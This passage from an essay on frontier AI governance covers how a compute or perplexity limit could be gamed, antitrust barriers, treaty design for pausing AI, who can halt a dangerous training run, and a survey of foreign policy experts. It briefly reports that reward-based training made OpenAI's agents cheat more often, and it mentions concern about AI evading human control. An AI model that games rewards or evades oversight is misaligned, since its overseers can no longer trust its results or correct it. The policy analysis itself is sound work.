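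Suppose the companies agree that no model may go below a perplexity of 4 without new safeguards. One of them stops at 4.1 and uses the rest of its computing power to have the model practise hacking. The model gets much better at hacking, while its perplexity stays the same or rises. The company has kept the agreement but still built the kind of model that the agreement was supposed to delay. Practice with rewards also made OpenAI's agents cheat more often, so the limit could steer companies towards a riskier kind of training.

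Kaplan's criticism seems right, but it isn't a reason to give up on limits. Companies could combine several measures, including tests of what a model can do after all its training, and let an outsider choose some of the tests. That would be harder to game, but also harder to agree on. None of the companies has accepted a limit yet, and they are still arguing about how to measure one.

If the leading AI companies agreed to hold back better products, they might also violate American antitrust law, which forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defense that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies take much less legal risk when they share safety research or adopt a rule on their own. To slow down together, they would probably want Congress to exempt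 the agreement or a regulator to impose the same limit on all of them.

### What a treaty would have to settle

Even a good American law would not bind China, and no treaty limits frontier AI today, though there is some interest in an agreement. Veiga notes that Xi Jinping, China's leader, warned in July of the need to keep AI from evading human control. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a new American movement, Team Human, that demands an international deal to slow AI down.

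*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty between China and NATO members that caps the computing power used to train any one model. A cap wouldn't stop progress, because developers would still find better methods and data. Countries would raise the cap as AI became safer, so they would need to know beforehand what counts as safe enough. Earlier treaties give little guidance, because none of those Finke examined, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

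A pause with a fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies would spend it preparing to race once it ended. A council of experts could decide when to end the pause based on the danger, but a government might not accept its verdict. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new international body works out the conditions for going further. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

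An international agreement would be difficult to enforce. Finke assumes that no country can switch off another's computers, so a country that cheated would mainly lose its reputation. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might accept that loss. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions suggest a stronger incentive to comply. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules, but this would work only while most countries depended on a few suppliers for those chips.

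### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a good test for all these arrangements. They ask who inside a company can stop a dangerous system, who outside it checks the decision, and what that person can do after disagreeing. They also ask what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested.

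OpenAI has stopped its own training and has told staff when they must halt a run, which partly answers whether insiders can stop training. But these staff still work for the company, and its leaders can change the rules. No frontier company has a general legal duty to wait for outsiders to finish checking one model before it trains the next.

The most revealing question is whether anyone outside a company can stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that no frontier company had described an outsider who could. Evaluators can ask, warn and publish. The June order is an exception, since the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from selling two models. But the government may know much less about Anthropic's models than METR, which has examined them for weeks and can't stop them. The government also doesn't have to explain its decision.

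Bank supervisors have both knowledge and power. They can work inside a bank without depending on it for pay, and can question it, then warn it, then give it orders. The auditors in the White House Accord will have neither this independence nor the power to give orders, because the companies will hire them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which Enron paid millions, approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed. Even supervisors with broad powers may not use them fully. Swiss regulators had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but didn't use their strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

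The paper proposes that each company start by publishing who holds each power, which it can do alone. Companies would then sign a contract letting an outside supervisor, paid from a common fund, halt certain training runs or releases. The contract would take effect only once enough companies had signed it, so that the first to sign wouldn't be stopping alone. Finally, a law would bind those that refused. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions and could benefit if companies adopted the idea.

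The contract addresses the fear that keeps rivals racing, but a company could leave it when stopping would be very expensive, which is also when the public would need it most. A law is much harder to leave, so the contract is useful mainly as practice for the law. Neither works if the people in charge can't shut the system down.

### What 350 foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what the world would look like in 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that only 5% expect domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI. More than 80% expect rules to be fragmented, and 75% expect companies and other non-state actors to gain power over governments. They consider a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement.

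The people who gave these gloomy answers know how governments work, but not necessarily how AI works. The 5% is not an estimate of the chance that institutions will prevent the worst outcomes, because institutions can fall behind and still prevent a catastrophe. Speed limits have never kept up with what cars can do, but the police can still stop a driver. Similarly, a regulator who understands only half of what a model can do may know enough to order it switched off.

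The experts split almost evenly on how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035, with 46% expecting only a few and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups. The answer affects which remedy could work. Governments can regulate a handful of companies if the ability stays concentrated, but if it spreads, Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a single chokepoint will fail, and societies will depend much more on their defences.

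More than 70% think a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change. The attack on Hugging Face tested that idea on a small scale. Within five months it had led to a state lawsuit, reports by outside investigators and new rules that OpenAI wrote for itself, but Congress had not passed a law giving anyone the power to stop a dangerous training run. A worse accident might persuade lawmakers to pass one. However, after lead poisoning killed the refinery workers in 1924, the first federal limits took almost fifty years.
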